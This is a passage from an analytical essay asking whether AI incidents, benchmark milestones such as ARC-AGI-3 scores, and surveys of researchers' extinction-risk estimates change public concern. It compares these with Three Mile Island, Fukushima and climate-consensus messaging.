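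Later polls could help distinguish these causes. If the break-in mattered, concern should have risen in both parties from late July, much as it did in 2023. If the election mattered, Democrats and Republicans should have moved further apart. Job worries should have the most effect among young people, and electricity bills should have the most effect near data centres. Annenberg could test the break-in's effect well by asking its questions a third time, because its second round ended shortly before the disclosure.

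### Three Mile Island and Fukushima

Nuclear power has a longer record of accidents and polls. On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident released little radiation and caused no immediate deaths. Two days later, the governor advised pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave. About 140,000 people left the area, many times the number he had advised to go. His advice acted partly as a fire alarm, because it gave people who were already nervous a socially acceptable reason to leave.

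In polls by CBS News and the *New York Times*, 69% of Americans approved of building more nuclear plants in July 1977, and 46% approved in April 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident. The 23-point drop probably overstates the accident's effect, because the polls were 21 months apart and opposition seems to have been growing before the accident. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had also opened twelve days before it.

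Allan Mazur (1981), in *Media Coverage and Public Opinion on Scientific Controversies*, argued that opposition to a technology rises and falls with the amount of news coverage, whatever the coverage contains. After Three Mile Island, opposition to nuclear power rose sharply, eased within months as news coverage declined, and rose again in the autumn, when a presidential commission published its findings. Support kept shrinking in the longer run, falling to 34% in the CBS series in 1986, after the far worse accident at Chernobyl. By then nuclear plants had also become notorious for running over budget, so the long decline can't all be due to accidents.

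In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. In CBS polls, American approval of new nuclear plants fell from 57% in July 2008 to 43% just after the accident. Pew found that support for promoting nuclear power fell from 47% in October 2010 to 39% in March 2011. Gallup's comparison is the neatest because it finished a survey a few days before the tsunami. In that survey 57% of Americans favoured nuclear energy, and the figure was the same a year later. By 2016 it had dropped to 44%, although there had been no new accident. Gallup suggested that cheap petrol had made people less interested in other sources of energy.

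In Japan the effect lasted much longer. Polls by the newspaper *Asahi Shimbun* found that the share of people who wanted to reduce or abolish nuclear power rose from 28% in 2007 to 41% a month after the accident, and opposition continued to grow that summer. The paper's polls did not show a majority in favour of restarting reactors until 2023, when energy prices had soared. The Japanese had lived through the evacuations and power shortages, which Americans had only seen on television.

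The American shifts ranged from about 8 points to at most 23, measured within weeks of each accident. Even an 8-point shift would probably have shown up in Quinnipiac's question about AI, but none did. The July break-in was much less frightening, though. Nobody had to leave home, and the damage was to computer systems that most people had never used. For most Americans, it was closer to Fukushima than to Three Mile Island, because they heard about it but it didn't disrupt their day.

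### Why concern fades or lasts

The economist Anthony Downs (1972) described the usual course of public attention, which he called the issue-attention cycle, in *Up and Down with Ecology*. At first the public takes little notice of a problem, though specialists may be alarmed by it. Then a dramatic event makes the public alarmed, but also cheerfully confident that society can fix the problem. People gradually realise how much a solution would cost, and that some of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem. They become discouraged or bored, or avoid thinking about it, and another issue takes its place. The problem then enters what Downs called a "prolonged limbo", in which it receives less attention, with occasional revivals of interest.

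Downs thought an issue was most likely to go through this cycle if most people did not suffer from it directly, if the arrangements that caused it benefited many people or a powerful few, and if it was not exciting enough to hold an audience. The first two conditions fitted AI quite well in the summer of 2026. Few Americans had been harmed by a runaway AI, and many found chatbots useful. Job losses and higher bills could change that, because they would remind many people of the problem every day.

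His theory is about attention, which can differ widely from belief. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports on a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken shortly before the break-in. In it, 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and didn't name AI, while about 2% thought it likely and did. The title is a little unfair, since people may leave a danger off such a list because they can't see what anyone could do about it. But the poll helps explain how concern could stay at around 50% in Pew's series for three years without much happening as a result, since most people were still concerned but had their attention on other issues.

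*After Disaster*, by the political scientist Thomas Birkland (1997), examines why some events have more lasting consequences than others. Birkland defined a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or suggests that greater harm is possible, affects a particular place or community, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at almost the same time. The last condition is close to common knowledge, and it means that officials can no longer leave the problem unaddressed without the public knowing about it.

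Birkland studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and concluded that an event matters most when organised groups are ready to use it. Congress had argued for well over a decade about who should pay for oil spills when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989. Environmental groups could now support the case they had been making for years with television pictures of dying sea otters. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year.

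The July break-in meets most of Birkland's conditions, but it had no obvious community of victims. Nobody lost a home or a fishing ground, so nobody had a personal reason to keep raising the subject after reporters stopped covering it. Some researchers and campaigners used the event, but they were already worried about AI. Lohmann's reasoning about protesters implies that onlookers learn less from such people than from newcomers.

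An accident can have lasting effects even if public attention fades. Downs observed that the organisations and programmes people set up while public interest in an issue is high usually outlive that interest. In December 1979, nine months after the Three Mile Island accident, American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants, and it still does so.

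## Do benchmark milestones change what people say?

A benchmark is a standard test that researchers give to one AI model after another. People can decide what score would worry them before any model reaches it, whereas they can't choose in advance which accident should count as a warning. When a model does reach that score, the result has a date and a number, and it is impersonal, so a worried engineer could cite it as social cover for speaking up.

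Grace ends her essay by urging people who think fire alarms matter to create them from benchmarks. She advises them to choose a measure early, before anyone has a social reason to play down the result, and to prefer one whose importance doesn't depend on personal judgement. They should then track progress carefully, tell the public how far away the benchmark still is, and get authorities to agree beforehand on what reaching it means and what precautions should follow.

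### One model, two scores

A test called ARC-AGI-3 met most of Grace's conditions. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, released it in March 2026. The player faces a series of simple grid games and has to work out the rules and goal of each, because nobody explains them. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the test, ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them had finished. A model's score on a level is, with a cap for very fast solutions,

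(human moves ÷ model's moves)²,

where "human moves" is the number that a typical successful player needed. A model that takes twice as many moves as people scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%.

The foundation also specified in advance that to beat the test, a model had to match people's efficiency, on average, in private games it had never seen. The best model at the time scored 0.5%.

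On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize published GPT-6 Astra's results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It had run the model in two harnesses, which are the software around a model that controls what it can see and remember.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

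In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's features to carry the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and to condense long sessions. Memory mattered more than reasoning effort here, since Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort.

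ARC Prize argues that a future AGI should be able to manage with its own notes, and that identical conditions allow a fair comparison between companies. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already made the opposite case in July. It reported that retaining reasoning and condensing old material raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. OpenAI's products use both settings.

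OpenAI has a point, because human players could remember their thoughts between moves. But the foundation had good reason to distrust harnesses. In its early trials, a specially built harness raised a model's score on one game from 0% to 97.1% but left it at 0% on another. The 99.9% score is probably more useful for judging what Astra can do in use, and the 62.7% score for comparing it with its rivals.

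The foundation's original rules excluded harnesses from official scoring but allowed a model to use its own tools behind the company's interface. They didn't specify which category memory belonged to. After OpenAI's July article, the test's designer, François Chollet, accepted general settings that a company had not developed for the test and that all its customers could use, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. That seems reasonable, but he was interpreting the rules after companies had scores to defend. Grace advises settling such questions early to avoid this.

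On the day of the launch, OpenAI quoted the foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, as saying that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might one day date the creation of AGI to about that time, and perhaps to that model. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but wrote, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most real-world situations.

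Yudkowsky might group this result with chess and Go, as another feat that people reinterpreted once a machine had managed it. However, the foundation had said when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Nobody had agreed in advance on what should follow from success. The result did not require any company to pause or any regulator to meet, so people could still argue about what it meant.

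The argument did not affect the comparison between the two models in the standard harness, where GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. Anyone who wanted to say that AI was advancing alarmingly fast could have cited those two figures. Astra's 62.7% is probably safer to cite than its higher score, because a sceptical listener can't object that the speaker left out the harness.

### What journalists passed on

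Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how widely this comparison spread and admits that the outlet had published it too. The Decoder had made a similar mistake in July, when it compared Sol's 38.3% on the public games with 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The Opus 5 figure was an official score, which the foundation never bases on the public games because they are easier.

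Other writers were more careful. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) led with the lower score on launch day, and the programmer Simon Willison gave both scores. These few examples can't show which figure most readers saw, but they suggest that two colleagues could easily have come away from the same news with different ideas of what had happened. That would make it harder for either to predict how the other would react if the subject came up.

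OpenAI also changed other scores after publishing its announcement. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the page. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, OpenAI first listed Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at 87.8%, then 78%, then 83%. Astra's score stayed at 97.6%, so its lead grew from about 10 points to about 20 in three hours and then shrank to about 15. That tier has only 43 problems, so ten points is about four problems.

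OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few points and that it was correcting the figures to give its best estimates. Some changes favoured Anthropic. But according to the announcement's small print, each score was the maximum at any level of effort, and taking a maximum inflates noisy results. If six equally good runs vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best will be about 2.5 points too high on average. Vincent Sunn Chen, who works on benchmarks at Snorkel AI, was not surprised by late changes but wanted companies to explain what they had changed.

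### When a test loses its credibility

SWE-bench Verified asks models to repair real faults in open-source software. Companies had long competed on it, but OpenAI withdrew its support in February 2026 after auditing 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen from those that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems, or about 82, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training.

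Rejecting correct solutions makes models look less capable than they are, while showing them the problems in advance makes them look more capable. An engineer who had cited a SWE-bench score to explain her worry therefore could not tell from the audit whether she had overstated her case. But a colleague could now dismiss the score without thinking about it, so citing it would do less to make her worry seem reasonable to others.

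When OpenAI presented its o3 model in December 2024, the model scored just over 25% on the FrontierMath test, compared with less than 2% for earlier models. A month later, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had funded the test's development and had apparently told its maker, the research group Epoch AI, to keep the funding secret until the day of the announcement. In June 2026, Epoch released a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*).

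The secrecy gave people good reason to discount o3's score, but it did not mean the score was wrong. Astra's result on the corrected problems suggests that people who saw o3 as a sign of rapid progress were right. A signal can therefore lose much of its social value and still be fairly good evidence.

### Do forecasters change their minds?

People who forecast AI follow benchmarks closely, so they should be among the most likely to respond to milestones. In late July 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was that "weakly general" AI would arrive on 23 August 2028. That was later than the site's forecast in August 2025, although benchmark scores had risen over the year.

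This apparent failure to update has innocent explanations. The Metaculus question requires a single system to pass several tests, including a strict conversation test and one that involves learning the 1980s video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from limited play. A forecaster may be very impressed by AI and still doubt that anyone will soon run those tests on one system.

The passage of time also pushes such dates back. Suppose forecasters think there is a 2% chance each month that the question will resolve. The median date is then always about 34 months away, because

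0.98³⁴ ≈ 0.5.

If eleven months pass without a result and nobody changes their mind about the technology, the forecast date moves eleven months later. A smaller shift means forecasters have become more optimistic about the pace. The July figure predates Astra's launch, so it can't show how forecasters responded to it.

A Forecasting Research Institute survey provides better evidence that experts lag behind benchmarks. The survey began on 20 April 2026 and asked about a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR estimates the longest software task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete 80% of the time. The estimate was 1.5 hours when the survey began. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the median forecasts.

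| Group | Expected by the end of 2026 | Median date for eight hours | Date for eight hours if the first forecast's pace continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 | September 2027 |
| Superforecasters (people with strong records) | 3.5 hours | 2028 | September 2027 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 | December 2027 |

The last column is a simple extrapolation. The experts' first forecast implies that the measure doubles about every seven months, and at that pace the measure would pass eight hours years before their median date. They may expect progress to slow sharply, or they may have made the common mistake of not working out what steady doubling implies.

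Even the first forecast may be too slow. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that METR's measure was doubling every 4.2 months. At that rate, the measure would reach about six hours by the end of the year. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute itself judged that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

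METR added a result for Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May, while the survey was still open. Comparing experts' forecasts from before and after that day would test more directly whether a milestone changes them, provided that the early and late respondents were otherwise similar.

Some specialists do revise their views in public. ARC Prize admitted that it had expected people to go on needing fewer moves than AI, then reported that Astra, with the adapter, had used fewer than the typical person on 96% of levels. Its earlier post, *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), said that "all intuition about AI capabilities" would need updating. But these statements were about what AI could do, and they came from people whose job is to measure it. Someone could accept them without saying that she is worried.

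### Telling people that AI is close

Most people probably never hear about any particular benchmark. Pew's measure of concern stayed near 50% from 2023 to 2026 while benchmark scores climbed, and Quinnipiac's question about harm drew almost the same answers in September as in March, although Astra came out between the two polls. Polls like these can't show how people would react if they heard the news and understood it, so a few researchers have tried telling people how fast AI might advance.

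The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to read that "transformative AI" might arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, or to read no forecast. They ran the experiment in March 2024, according to ScienceBlog. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs. The shorter timelines did not meaningfully change when people expected job losses, or how much they supported government responses such as retraining.

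If the four groups were equal in size, each had 610 people, and the margin of error on a difference between two of them would be up to about 5.6 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. A bigger limitation is that the forecasts barely changed how soon people expected job losses. If participants didn't believe the forecast, their unchanged views on policy don't show how they would react to one they did believe. They also read a date rather than seeing a record score, and the study was about jobs rather than catastrophe.

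The result is also compatible with a social fire alarm. A benchmark milestone could make people more willing to speak with little effect on their survey answers, as the article did in the experiment with tweets about the police. Menon and Zhang's questions would not have detected this greater willingness.

Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) used an outcome closer to voiced concern. In a survey experiment on AI and the economy with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, they recorded signatures on Change.org petitions as well as opinions. Signing a petition takes more effort than answering a survey question, but doing so among strangers is much easier than contradicting an employer. Respondents knew little about AI and automation, were widely pessimistic about jobs, and wanted the government to act.

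Researchers could also study real milestones if they measured opinion often enough. *Support for AI Development* (2024) describes a project that measured Americans' support daily on a scale from 1 to 7, to provide comparable figures before and after any event. On 14 April 2022, the average was 4.48, with a margin of error of about 0.36. A change between two such days would have to be about half a point to be detectable. Comparing the 30 days before a milestone with the 30 days after would lower that threshold to about 0.09 points, but other news in those weeks could also move the average.

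None of these studies shows whether a record score makes a worried specialist more likely to speak. Researchers could adapt the tweet experiment to find out. They would show a group of AI engineers the ARC-AGI-3 results and ask who would sign a public statement of concern. Half would get a version saying they saw the results before deciding to sign, and half a version saying they saw them afterwards. If more people signed the first version, the score would be giving them cover for speaking. Citing 62.7% to some engineers and 99.9% to others would then show whether the more disputed number gives less cover.

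## Do surveys of expert risk estimates change public concern?

An expert risk survey can help show whether the people who understand a machine are afraid of it, while a record score shows only what the machine can do. The survey might raise public concern by revealing that specialists are worried, and it might make specialists more willing to speak by showing them that others share their concern.

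### Four surveys of AI researchers

The best-known series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Grace has led four times. Her team asks people who have published in leading AI venues when machines will reach various abilities and what will follow. Since 2016 the team has asked for the probability of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction. In 2022 it added questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

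| Survey | Invited | Replied | Median risk estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,634 authors from two conferences | 352 (21%) | 5% |
| 2022 | About 4,300 authors from two conferences | 738 (17%) | 5% on two questions, 10% on a third |
| 2023 | About 20,000 authors from six venues | 2,778 (15%) | 5% on three questions, 10% on a fourth |
| December 2024 | 19,874 addresses, from six venues | 2,052 (10%), of whom the team counted 1,580 | 10% on the general question about extinction or disempowerment |

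The team did not publish the December 2024 results until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that 1,489 researchers answered some version of the extinction question. Of these, 51% put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

On the general question, the median doubled between the last two surveys, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People asked for a small probability tend to pick round numbers such as 5% or 10%, so the median can stay at 5% until about half the group picks 10% or more, and then jump. According to AI Impacts, between a third and a half of participants in 2023 answered 10% or more, depending on the question, so a small shift in answers was enough to double the median.

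A median also hides how worried the more worried half are. Even if everyone in the lower half had answered 5% in 2023, the upper half would have averaged

2 × 16.2% − 5% = 27.4%.

A journalist could therefore accurately report the same answers as "5%", "16%" or "more than a quarter, according to the more worried half".

### Who replies

The 51% who gave 10% or more in the latest survey were about 760 people, or less than 4% of the addresses the team wrote to. How well that 51% represents the whole field depends on how closely the researchers who didn't reply resemble those who did. Suppose people who would give 10% or more were twice as likely to reply as everyone else. If their true share is *x*, then 2*x* ÷ (1 + *x*) = 0.51, and *x* is about 34%. The survey would then have greatly overstated their share, but about a third of researchers would still give 10% or more.

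In October 2025 Grace answered the survey's critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The 2023 invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, which means few can have quit because of the questions about extinction. Only about 10% said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines.

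Her best reply is that researchers who had thought about that subject "a little" or "very little" gave the same median estimate, 5%, as everyone else. Someone who has barely considered a danger is unlikely to spend 15 minutes on a survey to publicise it. But people who find the whole subject silly may still have ignored the invitation. In 2024 the team asked people who had declined the survey for their reasons. Only twelve answered, and two of them wanted to prevent the consequences they expected from such research.

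Some known biases would make the estimates too low. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to reply and gave higher risk estimates when they did. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that these surveys may attract researchers optimistic about the field's potential. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented too, because their employers now publish less, but it is unclear whether this raises or lowers the estimates.

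### How wording moves the answers

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes a different complaint, that asking researchers for a probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI threatens extinction. The surveys can't test this, because any version of the question has to mention extinction. But they do show that wording affects the answers. In 2022 and 2023, the median was 10% for the question about extinction or disempowerment caused by "human inability to control" advanced AI, but 5% for the broader question about the same outcome caused by "future AI advances". The first can't be more likely than the second, because losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause that outcome. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to picture.

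The clearest case comes from the first survey, which asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people and, in a separate question, when machines could take over every occupation. The median answers were about 45 and 122 years away. If machines can do every task, they can presumably do every job, so the second date should not be later. Yudkowsky took the gap as a sign that the researchers' dates did not come from a settled view of the future.

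Commenters on his essay thought the order of the questions might explain it. Different researchers answered each question, and those who gave a date for all occupations had first given dates for particular jobs, such as surgeon and AI researcher, and had to think of a job that would be among the last to go. After that, the end of all human work may well have seemed further off. If so, the researchers' answers depended on what they had just been thinking about, though they weren't made up at random.

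The gap has narrowed since then but not closed. In the latest survey the two dates were 2042 and 2098, according to Portfolio, and the organisers say they don't know why the dates are so far apart. Repeating the same questionnaire can't explain the gap, because the order stays the same. The analysis adds some uncertainty too, because analysts have to fit a curve to each researcher's few answers and then decide how to combine the curves, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*.

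How a question is asked can change risk estimates much more than estimated dates. In *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues gave one group of people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". That group's estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in percentages. For example, an estimate a million times lower than 5% would be 1 in 20 million.

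Grace doubts that AI researchers who say 5% mean something as small as one in a million, because someone who believed that would more naturally enter 0% or 1%. She also notes that researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or slightly higher figures, when they should have given lower ones if the usual answer were a mistake. Both points are reasonable. She accepts that the forecasts are rough, that answers vary with the wording, and that many respondents may have been thinking of disasters other than literal extinction.

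### How experts disagree

A median of 10% does not mean the researchers agree that the risk is 10%. They also disagree about how fast AI should develop. Portfolio reports that 34% thought faster development would give the best outlook for the next five years, 29% preferred the current pace, and 34% preferred a slower one. Researchers can think a disaster has a 10% chance of happening and still worry more about other things. In the same survey, 83% were substantially or extremely concerned about AI spreading false information, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly chosen goals. In a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern.

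Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, about 10% of those he emailed. Their beliefs fell into two clusters, with some experts seeing AI as a tool that its owners can switch off and others seeing it as an agent that may resist control. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.57 on the claim that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, academics 3.27, and people in industry 3.57.

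Some of the apparent disagreement may come from wording. In the same survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that those risks are generally overstated, so at least 20% must have agreed with both. The two views are consistent, but a reporter could quote either one alone.

The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. Among all respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue common sub-goals such as self-preservation. Learning about such ideas may make people worry, or worried people may read about them. Field's survey included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme, so their answers do little to show which explanation is right.

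A larger study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons, and then revise their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of risk. They gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as usual. "Dangerous capabilities", such as deception and weapons design, had the highest figure in the published ranking of the most severe risks, at 21.5%.

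This sounds far more alarming than a 10% chance of extinction at any time, but the two can't be compared. A catastrophe here meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and a bad enough cyberattack could do the latter without threatening humanity. The figures also don't add up easily. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be

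1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%.

Few of the experts probably believe that. Many of the categories overlap, so one attack could count under several of them.

Members of a Delphi panel read the reasons behind each other's answers, which should protect them from the kind of cascade in which everyone copies the first two people. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that when the experts named their top three concerns, the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8% of lists, so the panel did not share one main worry.

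### The gateway belief model

Climate researchers have spent longer studying what happens when people learn what experts think. *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2015) proposes that people's beliefs about scientific agreement act as a gateway to their other views on climate change. In this account, people who learn that nearly all climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change become more convinced that it is happening and that humans are causing it, and more worried about it. These changes then make them more willing to support public action.

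In an experiment with 1,104 Americans, most participants read some version of a message that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. Among those who read it, the average estimate of scientific agreement rose from 67% to 80%. People whose estimates rose more also tended to change their beliefs about climate change more, and those whose beliefs changed more tended to become more supportive of action on it.

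In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024), Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues repeated the test with 10,527 people. The table converts their effects into the share of people above a given level on each measure, assuming that half were above it beforehand.

| What the message changed | Effect, in standard deviations | Share above that level afterwards |
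|---|---|---|
| Estimate of how many scientists agree | 0.47 | 68% |
| Belief in climate change and its human causes | 0.06 to 0.10 | 52% to 54% |
| Worry | 0.05, barely distinguishable from chance | 52% |
| Support for public action | No direct effect found | About 50% |

Another version of the message, which added that most scientists consider climate change a crisis, worked no better. Both messages had the largest effect on people who had underestimated the agreement or hadn't heard about it. Van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2022) combined 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccines, and found an effect of 0.55 on people's perceptions of what scientists believed and 0.12 on people's own beliefs.

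Dan Kahan objected in 2017 that the original experiment did not support its conclusion. In his reanalysis, people who had read the message did not differ significantly from the control group in their own beliefs or their support for action. The later steps in the model were based on correlations, and people may change all their answers together for some other reason. Van der Linden and colleagues replied that their model predicts indirect effects, which can be real even when the overall difference between groups is too small to detect.

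They are right about the statistics, but this also means that one message can have only a small effect. Suppose a fifth of any change in perceived agreement carries over to belief, and a fifth of the change in belief carries over to support for action. A shift of 0.47 in perceived agreement would then change belief by about 0.09 and support by about 0.02. An experiment would need roughly 40,000 people in each group to detect an effect of 0.02 reliably. The message would matter only if people heard it many times and each hearing added to the effect.

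The largest effect is the least impressive because people who have just read "97%" can repeat the number a few minutes later, whether or not they believe it.

AI has no equivalent of the 97% consensus among climate scientists, who agree that something is already happening, because AI researchers give widely scattered probabilities for something that may never happen. AI researchers come closest to a consensus on what to do. Portfolio reports that 72% of researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey wanted more work on AI safety, and "seven in ten AI researchers want more safety research" might work better as a consensus message than any probability of extinction.

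### What happens when people hear about AI risk

Grace says that all her surveys have received substantial attention, and the first was among the twenty most discussed papers of 2017. Any effect on public concern is hard to see in the polls. The results of her 2023 survey came out in January 2024, and Pew's measure of concern hardly changed between its 2023 and 2024 surveys. Most people probably never saw the results, so this is weak evidence about how seeing them would affect concern.

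Attendees at one public event did change their answers. In March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Soares and Kestin wrote, reports that 89 people answered the same questions before and after the event. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%.

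Those figures make the change look larger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so the median could only move in large steps. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 stayed in the same range, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. Those who had heard only a little about the subject moved most. Nine of these fifteen people raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none moved up and two moved down.

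The study had no control group, so we can't separate the effect of the talk from the effect of answering the same question twice. People may also have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, though their answers were anonymous. The audience already put the danger at 50% before the talk, so they were probably not typical of the public. The study does suggest that an hour of argument from a worried expert can change the views of people who are new to the subject, but it can't show by how much.

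In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) randomly assigned 10,800 people across three experiments to read different kinds of news headline. Some headlines presented AI as a catastrophic risk, and others described its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms such as bias. Whichever headlines they read, people worried more about present harms than about catastrophe. So warnings can raise private concern, at least for a few minutes. But the experiments tested the general story that AI might destroy humanity, not a figure from a survey.

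No published experiment seems to have randomly shown members of the public AI researchers' risk estimates and then measured how worried they were. Karger and colleagues ran a tournament that came close, but its participants were experts and superforecasters rather than members of the public. They spent months comparing forecasts and arguments, with rewards for persuading others. At the end, the AI experts' median estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was still about 3%, and the superforecasters' was about 0.4%. People who know a subject well, or who trust their own methods, may not change their estimates much when they learn that others disagree.

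### Is 5% alarming or reassuring?

A survey's effect on concern probably depends on what people expected it to show. A researcher who assumed her colleagues put the danger at zero may find 5% shocking, but most of the Harvard audience would have found it comforting. The 17% of Americans who told a pollster that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity would be reassured even by the estimates of the more worried half of the AI researchers. Similarly, the correction in the Saudi experiment affected only the men who had guessed too low.

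Experts' broader views could also reassure people. In a 2025 Pew survey that Portfolio cites, 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of the public. Someone who learned this and the 10% median together might reasonably end up no more worried than before.

The same estimate can also be presented in different ways, such as a 5% chance of disaster or a 95% chance of avoiding it. In September 2026, a Bloomberg article published in Greek as Insider.gr's *Bloomberg* said that AI probably wouldn't kill us all, but that the odds were still worryingly high. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, considers that absurdly high, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Bloomberg and Nanda both told people how to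 feel about the odds, which suggests that they didn't expect people to see how serious the risk was from the number alone.

Evidence from another field suggests that the format of a risk estimate matters. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) asked clinicians whether to discharge a psychiatric patient. The refusal rate was 21% among clinicians told that similar patients had a 20% chance of becoming violent, and 41% among those told that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would become violent. Reporting that "one researcher in four puts the chance at 25% or more" may therefore worry people more than reporting a median, because it brings actual researchers to mind.

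Visible disagreement among experts probably weakens the effect of surveys on public concern. In a survey experiment by Aklin and Urpelainen (2014), even modest dissent among scientists reduced Americans' support for environmental policy. Koehler (2016) found that quoting one expert from each side made people underestimate expert agreement, even when they had also seen how many experts were on each side. News stories about AI could easily pair experts this way. Field reports that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of catastrophe at 99% and Yann LeCun puts it at effectively zero. A reader who sees only those two estimates could conclude that nobody knows how large the risk is, although most surveyed researchers are at neither extreme.

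A chatbot's estimate of AI risk may not be independent of the expert surveys. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) posed the AI Impacts question to 241 models. Their training data may well include reports of the surveys, so someone who reads about a survey and then asks a chatbot for a neutral opinion could count the same source twice.

### Anonymous numbers and named people

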